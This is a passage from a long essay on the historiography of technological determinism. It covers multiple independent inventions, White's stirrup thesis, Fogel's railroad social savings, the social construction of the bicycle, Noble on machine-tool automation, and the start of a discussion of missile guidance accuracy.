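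Bikard looked instead at how scientists share credit. Scientists who repeatedly cite two papers side by side in the same brackets probably regard them as one discovery. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, a rate of less than 0.04 per cent. Most of those papers could not have qualified, though, because the method only works when each paper has several citations and the full text of papers citing both is available. If one paper in fifty could have qualified, the rate would be just under 2 per cent.

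Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the US Patent Office could hold an interference proceeding to determine which of two applicants claiming the same invention had it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, gathered the 1,329 interferences that ended between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divided that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years, which gives 0.02 per cent.

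That rate covers only legal disputes and probably misses most duplicate ideas, since an inventor who hears that a rival has filed may never apply. Even these few cases were not fully independent. Ganguli and colleagues found that rival inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs, presumably because neighbors pick up the same local knowledge. William Kingston (2004) read 270 interference files involving at least one foreign party and concluded that these inventions rarely came from individuals' spontaneous insights.

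Clancy also tried to estimate how often people reinvent something years after its patent. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents, examiners later cited about 14 per cent as grounds for calling someone else's application unoriginal. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and carry on, so Clancy estimated that at most 8 per cent of patented inventions are truly reinvented within a decade. He put little weight on the number, because some later applicants may have been copying, and other people who could have reinvented the thing will have searched the records and stopped.

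### Potter's 190 inventions

Potter's results look very different. He took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for parallel efforts. He counted descriptions of the idea, serious attempts to build it, and successes or near-successes, as long as the underlying concept could plausibly have worked. He found a parallel effort of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent). In 72 cases (38 per cent), someone else had succeeded or come close.

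Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his in America. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate of multiple invention from 1800 to 1970, and little difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

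Potter tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's British patent on vulcanised rubber, which Hancock apparently filed only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He was more lenient about ideas on paper. He counted the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for something similar in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs did. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and could hardly have made it work with the materials of the time. The 72 successes and near-successes are therefore the safer number. Even 72 may be somewhat high, since historians search much harder for forgotten rivals of the light bulb than for rivals of an obscure valve.

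### Twenty years of waiting

Clancy's rates differ from Potter's partly because the studies allowed different amounts of time between duplicate inventions. Hill and Stein counted two teams only if they finished within months of each other, while Potter allowed decades.

Clancy's arithmetic helps connect the two. Suppose someone drops an idea, and in each later year there is a 3 per cent chance that someone else will find it. The chance that nobody finds it is 0.97 in any one year and 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, over 20 years. If the yearly chance of finding it is 10 per cent, the 20-year figure is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The table extends the calculation.

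| Yearly chance that someone finds the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Chance that nobody has after 50 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | about 690 |
| 0.8% (Clancy's upper limit for patents) | 85% | 67% | 86 |
| 3% (roughly the rate for protein structures) | 54% | 22% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | under 1% | 7 |

At 3 per cent a year, the share of ideas with another discoverer would grow to 46 per cent after 20 years, which is between Potter's 38 and 55 per cent.

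The match is partly luck, because the calculation depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Clancy treated a project as taking one year. If it takes two, the same survey answers imply a lower yearly chance, and the probability that nobody finds the idea in 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. He also assumed that the yearly chance stays constant. It might rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as researchers move on and forget the question.

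### Why importance matters

The calculation also treats all ideas alike, but important problems have more potential discoverers because people who can see that a problem matters will work on it. The best evidence again comes from protein research. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started, and found that more teams worked on the promising ones. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

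Other fields show similar patterns. In Hagstrom's study, the most cited scientists were the most likely to have been beaten to a discovery. Simonton found that more prominent scientists took part in more multiples, and Lord Kelvin was involved in about 30. American patent examiners were more likely to reject a later application because of an earlier patent if the earlier patent was valuable.

Potter's high rate and Clancy's low ones can both be right, because Potter studied inventions that changed the world, while most papers and patents are minor. Clancy suggested that the broad course of science and technology is robust but its details are not. His figure of 10 per cent a year for important ideas is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it.

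The ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. Few people look for them, so if one person gives up, it may be a long time before another tries. Potter thought this danger was smaller than it seems, because his sample included inventions that people recognised as important only later, and the overall rate was still high. But he did not calculate a separate rate for those inventions, and he called his evidence weak.

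### Scientists cut off from one another

Once people hear of a discovery, they can no longer make it independently, so all these estimates miss those who would otherwise have done so. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying communities that stop hearing from each other.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists on opposing sides largely stopped meeting. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, found that citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share. They also found that before 1914, the titles of American papers resembled the closest German titles about as much as the closest American ones. The resemblance to German titles then declined every year until the war ended, and it did not fully recover.

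This is good evidence that what scientists study depends on whom they hear from. It is weaker evidence that either side would never have made the other's discoveries, since two groups can study different things for four years and still reach the same results later.

The Cold War limited contact between American and Soviet mathematicians. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians over four decades, and his student Vladimir Arnold solved a problem that David Hilbert had posed in 1900. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians did much less work in the school's subfields than would be expected from their numbers. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on such problems.

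American mathematicians cited Soviet work far more after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet the total number of papers and their citations changed little. At a rediscovery rate of 3 per cent a year, Americans should have been missing many of the ideas Soviet mathematicians had found in the preceding decades. Clancy suspects that the most important results had either already reached Americans or had American counterparts. Nobody has yet checked this by searching Western work for the results in leading Soviet papers that did not circulate abroad.

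Wartime nuclear research, which Kelly emphasizes, is the best case for inevitability here. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. All six started from the same published physics of fission. They wrote the formula differently and valued it differently, and only two used it in their experiments. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable but the way each team expressed and used it was not.

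### Old World and New World

The longest separation began when rising seas covered the land bridge between Siberia and Alaska, more than 10,000 years ago. Apart from brief visits such as the Norse landings in Newfoundland, people in the Americas then developed their technology alone until 1492. Kelly relies heavily on the comparison between the Americas and the Old World, as the AI start-up Mechanize did in a 2025 essay.

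People domesticated wheat, rice and maize in separate places. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo made blowguns, padded the darts with fibre, dipped them in poison and held the pipe with both hands close to the mouth. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 features that the ancient Andes shared with the ancient Mediterranean, including reed boats, bronze mirrors with handles and counting boards. He compiled the list to warn colleagues against taking such resemblances as proof of contact.

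Kelly also tested whether inventions appeared in the same order in different regions. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia (counted as one region). Of these, 22 also arose in the Americas. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order was identical everywhere. Kelly and a statistician found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 when they added the Americas.

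Those numbers are less impressive than they look. Troeng's catalogue leaves out anything that only one region invented. People must also learn to make blades before axes, and any list with many such pairs will come out in a similar order everywhere. The first Americans brought fire, stone tools and probably sewing, so some early items may have been inherited rather than reinvented. A shared order also does not imply shared timing. By 1492 Europeans had been smelting iron for more than two thousand years, but nobody in the Americas had started.

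The wheel is the best-known difference. Ogburn believed that people had probably invented it only once, and he wondered what conditions had been missing elsewhere. But in 1880 the French explorer Désiré Charnay had already found small clay animals on wheels in a grave on the slopes of Popocatépetl, and archaeologists have since found many more in Mexico. Ancient Mexicans understood the wheel and axle, but there is no sign that they built carts.

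The usual explanation for the lack of carts in pre-Columbian Mexico is that people had no animals to pull them. Horses had died out in the Americas, and the largest domestic animal in Mexico was the dog. This explains the missing ox-cart well and fits Ogburn's view that an invention needs the right surroundings. It does not explain why nobody made a handcart or a wheelbarrow, which a person can push. But even western Europeans, who had used carts since about 3500 BC, do not seem to have adopted the wheelbarrow until around the twelfth century AD, roughly a thousand years after the Chinese.

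## 1962 to the 1970s: whether the stirrup, the mill and the railroad remade societies

Counts of multiple inventions help to show whether an invention would have arrived without its inventor, but not how it changes a society. In the 1960s the medievalist Lynn White argued that the stirrup had helped create feudalism, and Heilbroner asked what kind of society a mill requires. The economist Robert Fogel calculated how much poorer the United States would have been without railroads.

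### From the stirrup to the fief

White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) has chapters on the stirrup, on farming and the plough, and on the growth of machinery. The stirrup chapter caused the longest argument. *Determined disjunction* (2019), a study of the book's changing reputation, credits White with largely creating the study of medieval technology.

By feudalism White meant an arrangement in which a lord granted a follower land, called a fief, in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. Many historians already looked for its origins among the Franks of the eighth century. The German historian Heinrich Brunner had suggested in the nineteenth century that the Franks granted land in order to pay for cavalry, and White tried to explain why they suddenly wanted cavalry. Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, traces his reasoning, which has five links:

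- Stirrups reached western Europe, and in the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw their value before his contemporaries did.
- A rider braced by stirrups could clamp a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of a galloping horse. Historians call this mounted shock combat.
- The Franks therefore stopped fighting mainly on foot and began fighting mainly on horseback.
- Warhorses and armour cost far more than an ordinary farmer could afford, so Charles took land from the Church and granted it to men who would serve as horsemen.
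- His successors spread these grants over much of Europe, and the horsemen who held them became a ruling class.

White's evidence for the change in fighting came partly from weapons. The Franks replaced throwing axes with longswords and lances, and adopted a spear with a crosspiece below the blade. White thought the crosspiece stopped the spear from going in too deep, a problem that would arise mainly when a horse supplied the force.

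White also thought the change was abrupt. He wrote of the stirrup, "Immediately, without preparatory steps, it made possible mounted shock combat" (reprinted in the newsletter Tedium, 2022). But he was not a hard determinist. He wrote in the same chapter that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and gave the Anglo-Saxons as an example of people who had stirrups but did not change how they fought.

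### What happened to each link

The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton reviewed White's book in 1963 under the title "Technical Determinism", with Sawyer taking the stirrup and Hilton the plough. Sawyer's main objection was that the stirrup made new ways of fighting "possible, not inevitable", so it could not explain by itself why the Franks adopted them. White had already conceded this in his remark about the door. But if the stirrup made the new ways of fighting possible for Franks and Anglo-Saxons alike, then differences between the two peoples must explain much of the outcome, and White had said little about those differences.

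England is a difficult case for White's argument. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066, and the Normans introduced their fiefs to England by conquest. Chinese riders commonly used stirrups by the fifth century, long before the Franks did. Even so, the stirrup could have been necessary for Frankish feudalism.

Experiments with saddles later weakened the claim that stirrups were necessary. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, used archaeological finds to reconstruct a Roman cavalry saddle with four horns that gripped the rider. The historian Ann Hyland, an experienced horsewoman, tried one on her own horse. They found that a rider without stirrups could sit firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance. This is the firmest result in the controversy because the experiment can be repeated.

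The dates also undermined White's argument. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach re-examined the sources, and Bachrach addressed White's points one at a time. Hemming judges that they largely demolished the support for White's argument, and White never answered them. The military historian Matthew Bennett later wrote that pictures show no stirrups in the West until at least a century after Charles Martel. Philippe Contamine, another military historian, pointed to the Bayeux Tapestry of about 1080, in which Norman riders still throw their lances or stab overhand. If the tapestry is accurate, the charge with a lance under the arm was not yet standard some 350 years after the land grants it was supposed to explain.

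A society of rural warrior families may even have come first and produced the cavalry. The military historian Stephen Morillo argued that cavalry tends to dominate where central government is weak, as it also did at times in Japan and China. Good infantry needs a state that can drill large numbers of men together, whereas nobles who already own horses can train their own sons.

White's thesis is still taught, although its evidence has not held up. Hemming quotes a 2021 edition of a university textbook that still traces the bond between lord and vassal to the stirrup. Some historians also think White's boldness was useful. According to John Lienhard, an engineer who broadcast on the history of invention, Alex Roland argued in 2003 that four decades of criticism had reasserted the importance of White's generalisation. That is fair to White as the founder of a subject, but few specialists defend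 the causal chain itself.

### The mill, and where Heilbroner drew the limits

Marx's pairing of the hand-mill with the feudal lord has a similar problem. The French historian Marc Bloch showed in 1935 that many medieval lords disliked hand-mills. A lord could require his tenants to use his watermill and charge them for it, but a family with a hand-mill could grind grain at home for free. In 1331 the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones.

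Heilbroner avoided this difficulty by taking "hand-mill" to mean late medieval technology in general. His claim that each technology requires a certain workforce and kind of supervision does not depend on who owned which mills. But the claim is harder to test, because the technology of a whole age has no single date of arrival and no neighbouring society that lacked it.

In the less-quoted last third of his 1967 essay, Heilbroner mostly qualified his argument. He admitted that we know very little about why some societies invent a great deal and others hardly at all. Rewards also steer invention. French and English makers tried interchangeable parts, the system in which any part fits any copy of a machine, but it took root in neither country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds. Heilbroner even turned Marx's line around,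 writing that "the rising inventor-manufacturer" gave us the steam-mill, as well as the steam-mill giving us the manufacturer.

Heilbroner kept determinism but limited it to the West since about 1700, and he expected it to hold until the public gained far more control over technology. He argued that under capitalism, markets decided which machines spread and governments had few means of guiding them, so people experienced technology as a force from outside. If he was right, the stirrup is a poor example of determinism, because no competitive market pushed eighth-century warriors to adopt it.

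Given these limits, critics have sometimes read the essay harshly. Bimber's chapter in the volume that Smith edited with Leo Marx treats it as representative of law-like determinism. Heilbroner's own chapter in that volume, "Technological Determinism Revisited" (1994), is softer and describes economic motives as the link between machines and society. A new machine changes which activities are profitable, and people who want higher incomes respond in broadly similar ways, so the result looks orderly. Heilbroner recommended determinism as a guide to what historians should look for, and no longer relied on a fixed sequence of stages.

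The 1994 version is more believable. It holds that machines affect society largely through costs and prices, and historians can measure how much a particular machine lowered them.

### Fogel's question about railroads

Many historians in 1960 thought that railroads had made American growth possible. The economist W. W. Rostow called their influence "decisive" for the country's take-off into sustained growth. The railroads had beaten the canals, Chicago had overtaken St Louis partly because it had better rail connections, and output rose and fell with railroad building.

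Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that a technology can replace its rival completely while being only slightly better. If a Chicago merchant makes nine cents a bushel on wheat sent by water, and rail saves two cents, switching raises the merchant's profit by 22 per cent, so every merchant switches. But two cents a bushel on all the wheat that moved between regions in 1890 came to only $3.3 million, in an economy that produced $12 billion.

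To measure the gain, Fogel introduced the social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work without a given technology:

social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*₁

Here *P*₀ is the price without the technology, *P*₁ is the price with it, and *Q*₁ is the quantity people bought at that lower price. In *Social savings*, Leunig (2010) gives the example of a million people paying $8 for something that used to cost $10, a social saving of $2 million.

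That figure assumes that all one million would still have paid $10. Suppose only 600,000 would have, and the other 400,000 would have dropped out evenly as the price rose. The first group gains $1.2 million, and the others gain $1 each on average, or $0.4 million, so the true benefit is $1.6 million. The social saving therefore tends to overstate the benefit, especially when the price has fallen a long way. Fogel wanted this bias because if even an exaggerated figure turned out small, railroads could not have been indispensable.

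### Adding up the cost of a country without trains

Fogel's first calculation covered wheat, corn, beef and pork moving from Midwestern markets to the East and South in 1890, about 15.7 million tons. Shipping grain from Chicago to New York cost about 0.14 cents per ton-mile by water and 0.52 cents by rail. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926, but on freight charges alone water would still have been cheaper. Fogel then added the costs that these charges left out.

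| Cost of using water instead | How Fogel estimated it | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Freight charges | Water rates over longer routes, minus what shippers actually paid | −38 |
| Lost cargo | Insurance at about 1% of the goods' value | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | Two transfers per ton at 50 cents each | 16 |
| Slow boats and frozen canals | Interest and storage on extra stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | A tenth of the goods, carried 50 miles at 25 cents per ton-mile | 20 |
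| Canals and river works paid for by taxes | 6% a year on $293 million | 18 |
| Total | | 70 |

Fogel found a clever way to price slow boats and frozen canals. People had treated the winter freeze as a decisive argument for railroads without estimating its cost. Fogel reasoned that Eastern cities could have got through the winter by holding more food. If boats took a month longer than trains and the water routes closed for five months, the cities would have needed extra stocks worth half a year's shipments, or about $297 million. Interest on that sum at 6 per cent is $18 million, and storage would have cost about $30 million.

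The total of $70 million is about 0.6 per cent of national product. When Fogel repeated the calculation with wagons as the only alternative, the loss rose to more than a third of national product. Railroads therefore saved a great deal over wagons but very little over boats, at least on routes between cities that boats could reach.

Most farms were not beside a river, so in his 1964 book Fogel added the shorter trips from farms to Midwestern markets to his estimate. He assumed that without railroads, land more than 40 miles from navigable water would have gone out of farming, losing about $154 million a year in rent. Higher transport costs on the remaining land came to at most $94 million. Adding the loss on long-distance trade brought the total to $321 million, or 2.7 per cent of 1890 national product. A rougher estimate for all freight, but not passengers, gave an upper limit of 4.7 per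 cent.

The economic historian Lance Davis later summarised Fogel's book as showing that, without railroads, Americans would have reached their 1 January 1890 income by 31 March of that year. Fogel's 1962 article also estimated a delay of three months, but that was for a 1 per cent loss from the long-distance farm trade alone. At the same rate of growth, a loss of 4.7 per cent is a delay of about fourteen months, which is still short for a technology that supposedly made the economy.

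Fogel also checked whether railroads had created modern industry by buying its products. Railroads accounted for about 17 per cent of the growth in iron output between the early 1840s and 1860, and less than 5 per cent of the growth in coal. The economist Douglass North noted that in 1860 American stove makers added about as much value as the makers of rails.

### Too high or too low

Some critics thought the estimate too high and others thought it too low. J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton objected that people travel and ship less when it costs more. Fogel accepted in 1979 that allowing for this would cut his farm estimate by 28 per cent. Other critics pointed out that he used the prices railroads and boats charged, which may differ from what the transport cost to provide. He also assumed that canals could have taken far more traffic at the same cost per ton. Davis adds that Fogel guessed the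 cheapest routes instead of solving the mathematical problem of finding them.

The most important objection came from the economist Paul David, who argued in 1969 that cheap transport lets other industries grow, and that some become more efficient as they grow. He suggested that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving, but he did not name the industries. Leunig gives the example of the mail-order firm Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears needed fast, reliable nationwide delivery, which canals could hardly have provided. The social saving also leaves out structural change, such as people moving from farms to factories.

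For decades nobody could say how much this mattered. Comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that did not could show a large gain even if the country as a whole had gained nothing, because a line that helps Chicago may do so by taking business from St Louis.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured each county's "market access", which rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other places, especially populous ones. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, with and without railroads. Track laid hundreds of miles away can change a county's access, so the measure picks up losses as well as gains. They then estimated how much farmland rose in value as access improved between 1870 and 1890, and concluded that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by about 64 per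 cent, an annual loss equal to 3.4 per cent of national product. They revised the annual loss to 3.2 per cent in the final version of the study.

A much better method therefore gave an answer only a little above Fogel's 2.7 per cent. The study counts only losses that show up in the price of farmland, so its estimate could not have exceeded 5.35 per cent of national product, the cost of losing every acre.

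In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) turned to manufacturing and came much closer to David's position. Census records show that manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar they sold. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as a sign that firms were producing too little, perhaps because they could not borrow or faced little competition. If cheaper freight leads such a factory to sell $100 more, it uses about $80 more in inputs and the country gains $20. Fogel's method counts that gain as zero because it assumes that extra inputs add only as much value as they cost.

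They estimate that, with the American population held fixed, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railroads. Adding Fogel's direct 2.7 per cent, which this estimate excludes, brings the total to 8.2 per cent, about three times his figure. Railroad companies captured only about 7 per cent of the social return, which is one reason their profits are a poor guide to the railroads' importance.

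The larger estimate depends on how one interprets the 20-cent gap. Part of the gap may be costs that the census missed, such as wear on machinery, in which case the gain would be smaller. Either way, a social saving is a ceiling on the gain only if the activities that would shrink without the technology were worth no more than they cost. This limit also applies to later studies that used the method, including those of steam power.

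### What would have happened instead

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also give a much larger figure, 27 per cent, based on a different assumption about population. The 5.5 per cent estimate keeps the population at its 1890 level and lets workers become worse off without railroads. The 27 per cent estimate keeps workers as well off as they were and lets the population be smaller, on the grounds that fewer immigrants would have come. It therefore describes mostly a smaller country, not one with poorer workers, and many of the missing people would have been working elsewhere. Neither assumption is wrong, but either figure should be quoted with its assumption.

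Leunig considers this habit of spelling out the alternative the most appealing feature of such work. A historian who calls railroads "decisive" is claiming that something would have gone differently without them, but usually doesn't say what. Fogel specified an alternative of 37 new canals totalling 5,000 miles, and used detailed maps to check the routes and gradients as a canal engineer would.

Fogel's estimate that his proposed canals would recover about 30 per cent of the losses in local farm trade was specific enough for later researchers to test. Donaldson and Hornbeck added the same canals to their model of the transport network and found that they would make up only 13 per cent of the loss from removing railroads, because boats could not match a dense rail network that ran close to most farms.

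White never said how Charles Martel's men would have fought without stirrups, or whether Charles would still have needed to buy their loyalty with land. The saddle experiments suggest that the men could have fought on horseback anyway. The question about loyalty is harder, because rulers with little cash and few officials had reasons to pay their followers in land whether or not those followers rode.

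## 1977 to 1999: the case for social shaping, from bicycles to missile guidance

Fogel asked what Americans would have used if nobody had built railroads. From the late 1970s, some historians and sociologists asked whether a machine's designers could have designed a different one that worked, and why they chose the one they did. The historian David Noble and the political theorist Langdon Winner published books in 1977 on who controls technology. In 1985 MacKenzie and Wajcman collected many of the resulting case studies in *The Social Shaping of Technology*, which they revised heavily in 1999.

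Ruth Schwartz Cowan's chapter on refrigerators is typical of the collection. In the 1920s American households could buy an electric refrigerator, which used a motor to compress its coolant, or a gas refrigerator, which used a small flame and was silent because it had almost no moving parts. General Electric and General Motors spent large sums on developing and advertising electric models. Power companies promoted them too, because a refrigerator uses electricity day and night. Most of the gas firms were small and short of money, and Cowan concluded that the electric refrigerator won because its makers were richer.

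She may be right, but compressors also use energy more efficiently, so nobody can be sure that gas would have won with equal spending. Many of these case studies have the same weakness. Historians can document that an alternative existed and why people dropped it, but not how good it would have become.

### The high-wheeled bicycle

The best-known case is the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used it to explain a method now called the social construction of technology (SCOT). Trevor Pinch had studied how physicists settle disputes. Wiebe Bijker came to the subject through Dutch student campaigns over the arms race and nuclear power, as he recalls in Vermeulen and Bijker (2018).

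Strong constructivists borrowed a rule from the sociology of science, that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. So they will not explain a design's success by saying that it worked better.

Pinch and Bijker begin with "relevant social groups", whose members attach the same meaning to a device. Their main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, the Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its typical riders were well-off young men who treated cycling as a sport. Custom kept women on tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told one young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Anti-cyclists also counted as a group, since they cared enough about bicycles to throw stones at riders.

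The next step is to show "interpretive flexibility", meaning that groups understand the same device differently and their views lead to different designs. The pedals of an Ordinary turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by one wheel circumference. At 60 turns a minute, a 56-inch wheel travels at 10 miles an hour and a 40-inch wheel at about 7. Sporting riders therefore wanted bigger wheels, and makers supplied them. Women and older men cared more about the danger of flying over the handlebars if the front wheel hit a stone, since the rider sat almost directly above it. Other makers responded by making the front wheel smaller and moving the saddle back. Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 went further and drove the rear wheel with a chain.

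Older histories arranged these machines in a line that led to the modern bicycle, with Lawson's as an important link and several rivals as oddities. Buyers in 1880 could not have known which designs would lead there, and Pinch and Bijker pointed out that Lawson's machine failed commercially while some of the supposed oddities sold.

The last step is "closure", when people stop arguing about a design because they regard the problem as solved, whether or not it is. Pinch and Bijker took the idea from physics. In 1967 Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was slightly flattened, which threatened Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit. Henry Hill later published a contradictory measurement, and most physicists treated the matter as settled without looking for flaws in his experiment. Advertisers tried to end the argument about safety in a similar way for the Facile, a smaller high-wheeler, by promising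 "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and forward seat made it risky.

Pinch and Bijker therefore dated the invention of the safety bicycle to the nineteen years from 1879 to 1898. By then, people took for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a diamond frame, a chain driving the rear wheel and air-filled tyres.

### The air tyre and a dispute over facts

John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, patented an air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Many engineers expected it to slip on mud, and the public laughed at its sausage shape. Sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem. Then riders on air tyres beat everyone else in races. Pinch and Bijker describe this as closure by redefining the problem, because the tyre won acceptance as a way to go faster.

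This example is weaker support for social construction than it first appears. Cyclists' love of speed was social, but race results were not socially negotiated. A chain also made the high wheel unnecessary. With twice as many teeth on the front sprocket as on the rear, a 28-inch wheel travels as far per turn of the pedals as an ungeared 56-inch wheel. In 1885, three years before Dunlop's patent, the makers of the Rover safety bicycle were already advertising it as the fastest cycle ever made. Engineers removed much of the conflict between speed and safety by finding a way to provide both.

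The method is also circular. Researchers find the groups by looking for people who mention the device in the same way, according to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*. Groups sorted this way are bound to differ in the meaning they give the device, so those differences prove little unless makers changed their designs in response.

In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton raised a more basic objection in *Technology and Culture*. He argued that Pinch and Bijker had relied on popular cycling histories that were often wrong, so their theory rested on bad facts.

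He was right to distrust the popular histories. *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?* (2016) describes how writers copied one another's stories for more than a century, including tales of inventors whose machines probably never existed. One doubtful case is the bicycle Kirkpatrick Macmillan supposedly built. Another is a chain-driven French machine, supposedly made by the inventor Eugène Meyer around 1870 but probably a later fake. Pinch and Bijker's chart of the traditional story includes a Macmillan bicycle and a "Guilmet" bicycle, a name historians attach to the French machine. They drew the chart to criticise the idea that the bicycle developed in a straight line, but they did not question whether the machines were genuine.

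The account of the air tyre is also open to doubt. Dunlop recalled that, before he fitted a tyre to his son's tricycle, he rolled an air-tyred wheel and a solid-tyred one across his yard, and the air-tyred wheel went further. If he noticed the gain in speed from the start, racing publicised an advantage he already knew about rather than redefining the problem.

Pinch and Bijker replied that they had used the bicycle to illustrate a method, and that which facts matter depends on the questions a historian asks. This is a stronger defense of the method, which anyone can apply to better sources, than of the bicycle as evidence. A case can show that social groups shaped a design only if the events happened roughly as described.

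Some later bicycle history does support them. A tyre whose casing and inner tube formed one inseparable piece, usually glued to a wooden rim, dominated the American market from the late 1890s to the 1930s. Rubenson notes that it was almost unknown elsewhere. Cyclists on both sides of the Atlantic adopted air tyres but settled on different forms.

Closure was also not always final. Californians built the first mountain bikes in the 1970s, and Paul Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* used them to question both "stabilisation" and the way SCOT defines its groups. Cox (2018), in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, says that popular writers took Pinch and Bijker to mean that the bicycle stopped developing once its design had stabilised. But Pinch and Bijker wanted to get rid of stories with a fixed end point.

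### Who prepares the tape

Noble studied a choice that mattered more to the workers who used the machines. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into shape, and until the 1940s skilled machinists usually guided them by hand. Engineers then developed two ways of automating the work. In record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements on magnetic tape, then repeats them to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer in an office converts the engineering drawing into numbers on a tape, so nobody has to make the part by hand first.

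General Electric built a record-playback system in 1946 and 1947 but did little with it. Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter blades, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who demonstrated a machine in 1952. The US Air Force paid for most of the work. Noble estimated that it spent at least $62 million to develop and spread numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and it bought more than 100 of the machines for its contractors.

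In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control because it gave them more power over the work. General Electric had a large strike in 1946. Machinists could set their own pace because managers did not know exactly how long a job should take. Record-playback left that knowledge with the machinist who made the tape, while numerical control moved it to an office. Noble also thought that cost could not explain the choice. Early numerical control was expensive, and its programs needed large computers that small workshops could not afford. The expense mattered less to aircraft companies, because the Air Force often covered their costs and added a profit.

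The main counter-argument is that recording a machinist's movements was poorly suited to the parts the Air Force wanted. Wing panels and other parts had complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut accurately by hand even once, so there would have been no good performance to record. A recording also preserves the machinist's hesitations and mistakes. If the design changes, someone has to make the part again to record it, whereas a programmer can change a few numbers.

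Programming was expensive in the 1950s, but computing became much cheaper while skilled labour did not, so someone thinking twenty years ahead could reasonably have preferred numerical control. Record-playback did catch on in spray painting, where painters taught early robots by guiding the arm through the job once, and the robot then repeated it. Painting does not require accuracy to a thousandth of an inch, which suggests that firms used record-playback where it suited the task.

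It is also unclear whether record-playback would have protected machinists. Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in General Electric's publicity department, wrote a novel, *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record the movements of a factory's best machinist and the factory then no longer needs machinists.

Noble's argument is most persuasive for ordinary parts, which machinists could make well by hand and record-playback might have made cheaply. For aircraft parts, managers' wish for control and the technical requirements both favoured the same machine, so we cannot tell from the outcome which mattered more.

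He also argues persuasively that numerical control did not determine who would do the programming after firms bought the machines. Managers had hoped to run them with unskilled workers, but someone still had to notice worn cutters and errors in the program. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where the union was strong, operators routinely edited the programs themselves, while many American managers forbade it. From the 1970s, cheap computers built into the machines let many machinists write programs on the shop floor.

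### Missile accuracy

MacKenzie chose a harder case for social shaping. An intercontinental missile guides itself by measuring its own acceleration, with no help from outside. American missiles became more accurate with almost every generation. Engineers measure accuracy by "circular error probable", the radius of a circle in which half the warheads would land. It fell from more than a mile for the missiles of about 1960 to roughly 100 metres for the MX missile of 1986. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had described this kind of steady improvement as a "natural trajectory", a path that engineers follow because the next step seems obvious.

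A warhead travelling 10,000 kilometres leaves its rocket at about 7.2 kilometres a second. If the guidance system's measurement of that speed is off by 30 centimetres a second, the warhead lands almost 2 kilometres from its target. Landing within 100 metres requires an error of less than 2 centimetres a second, even if nothing else goes wrong. Improving accuracy that much takes decades of funding.

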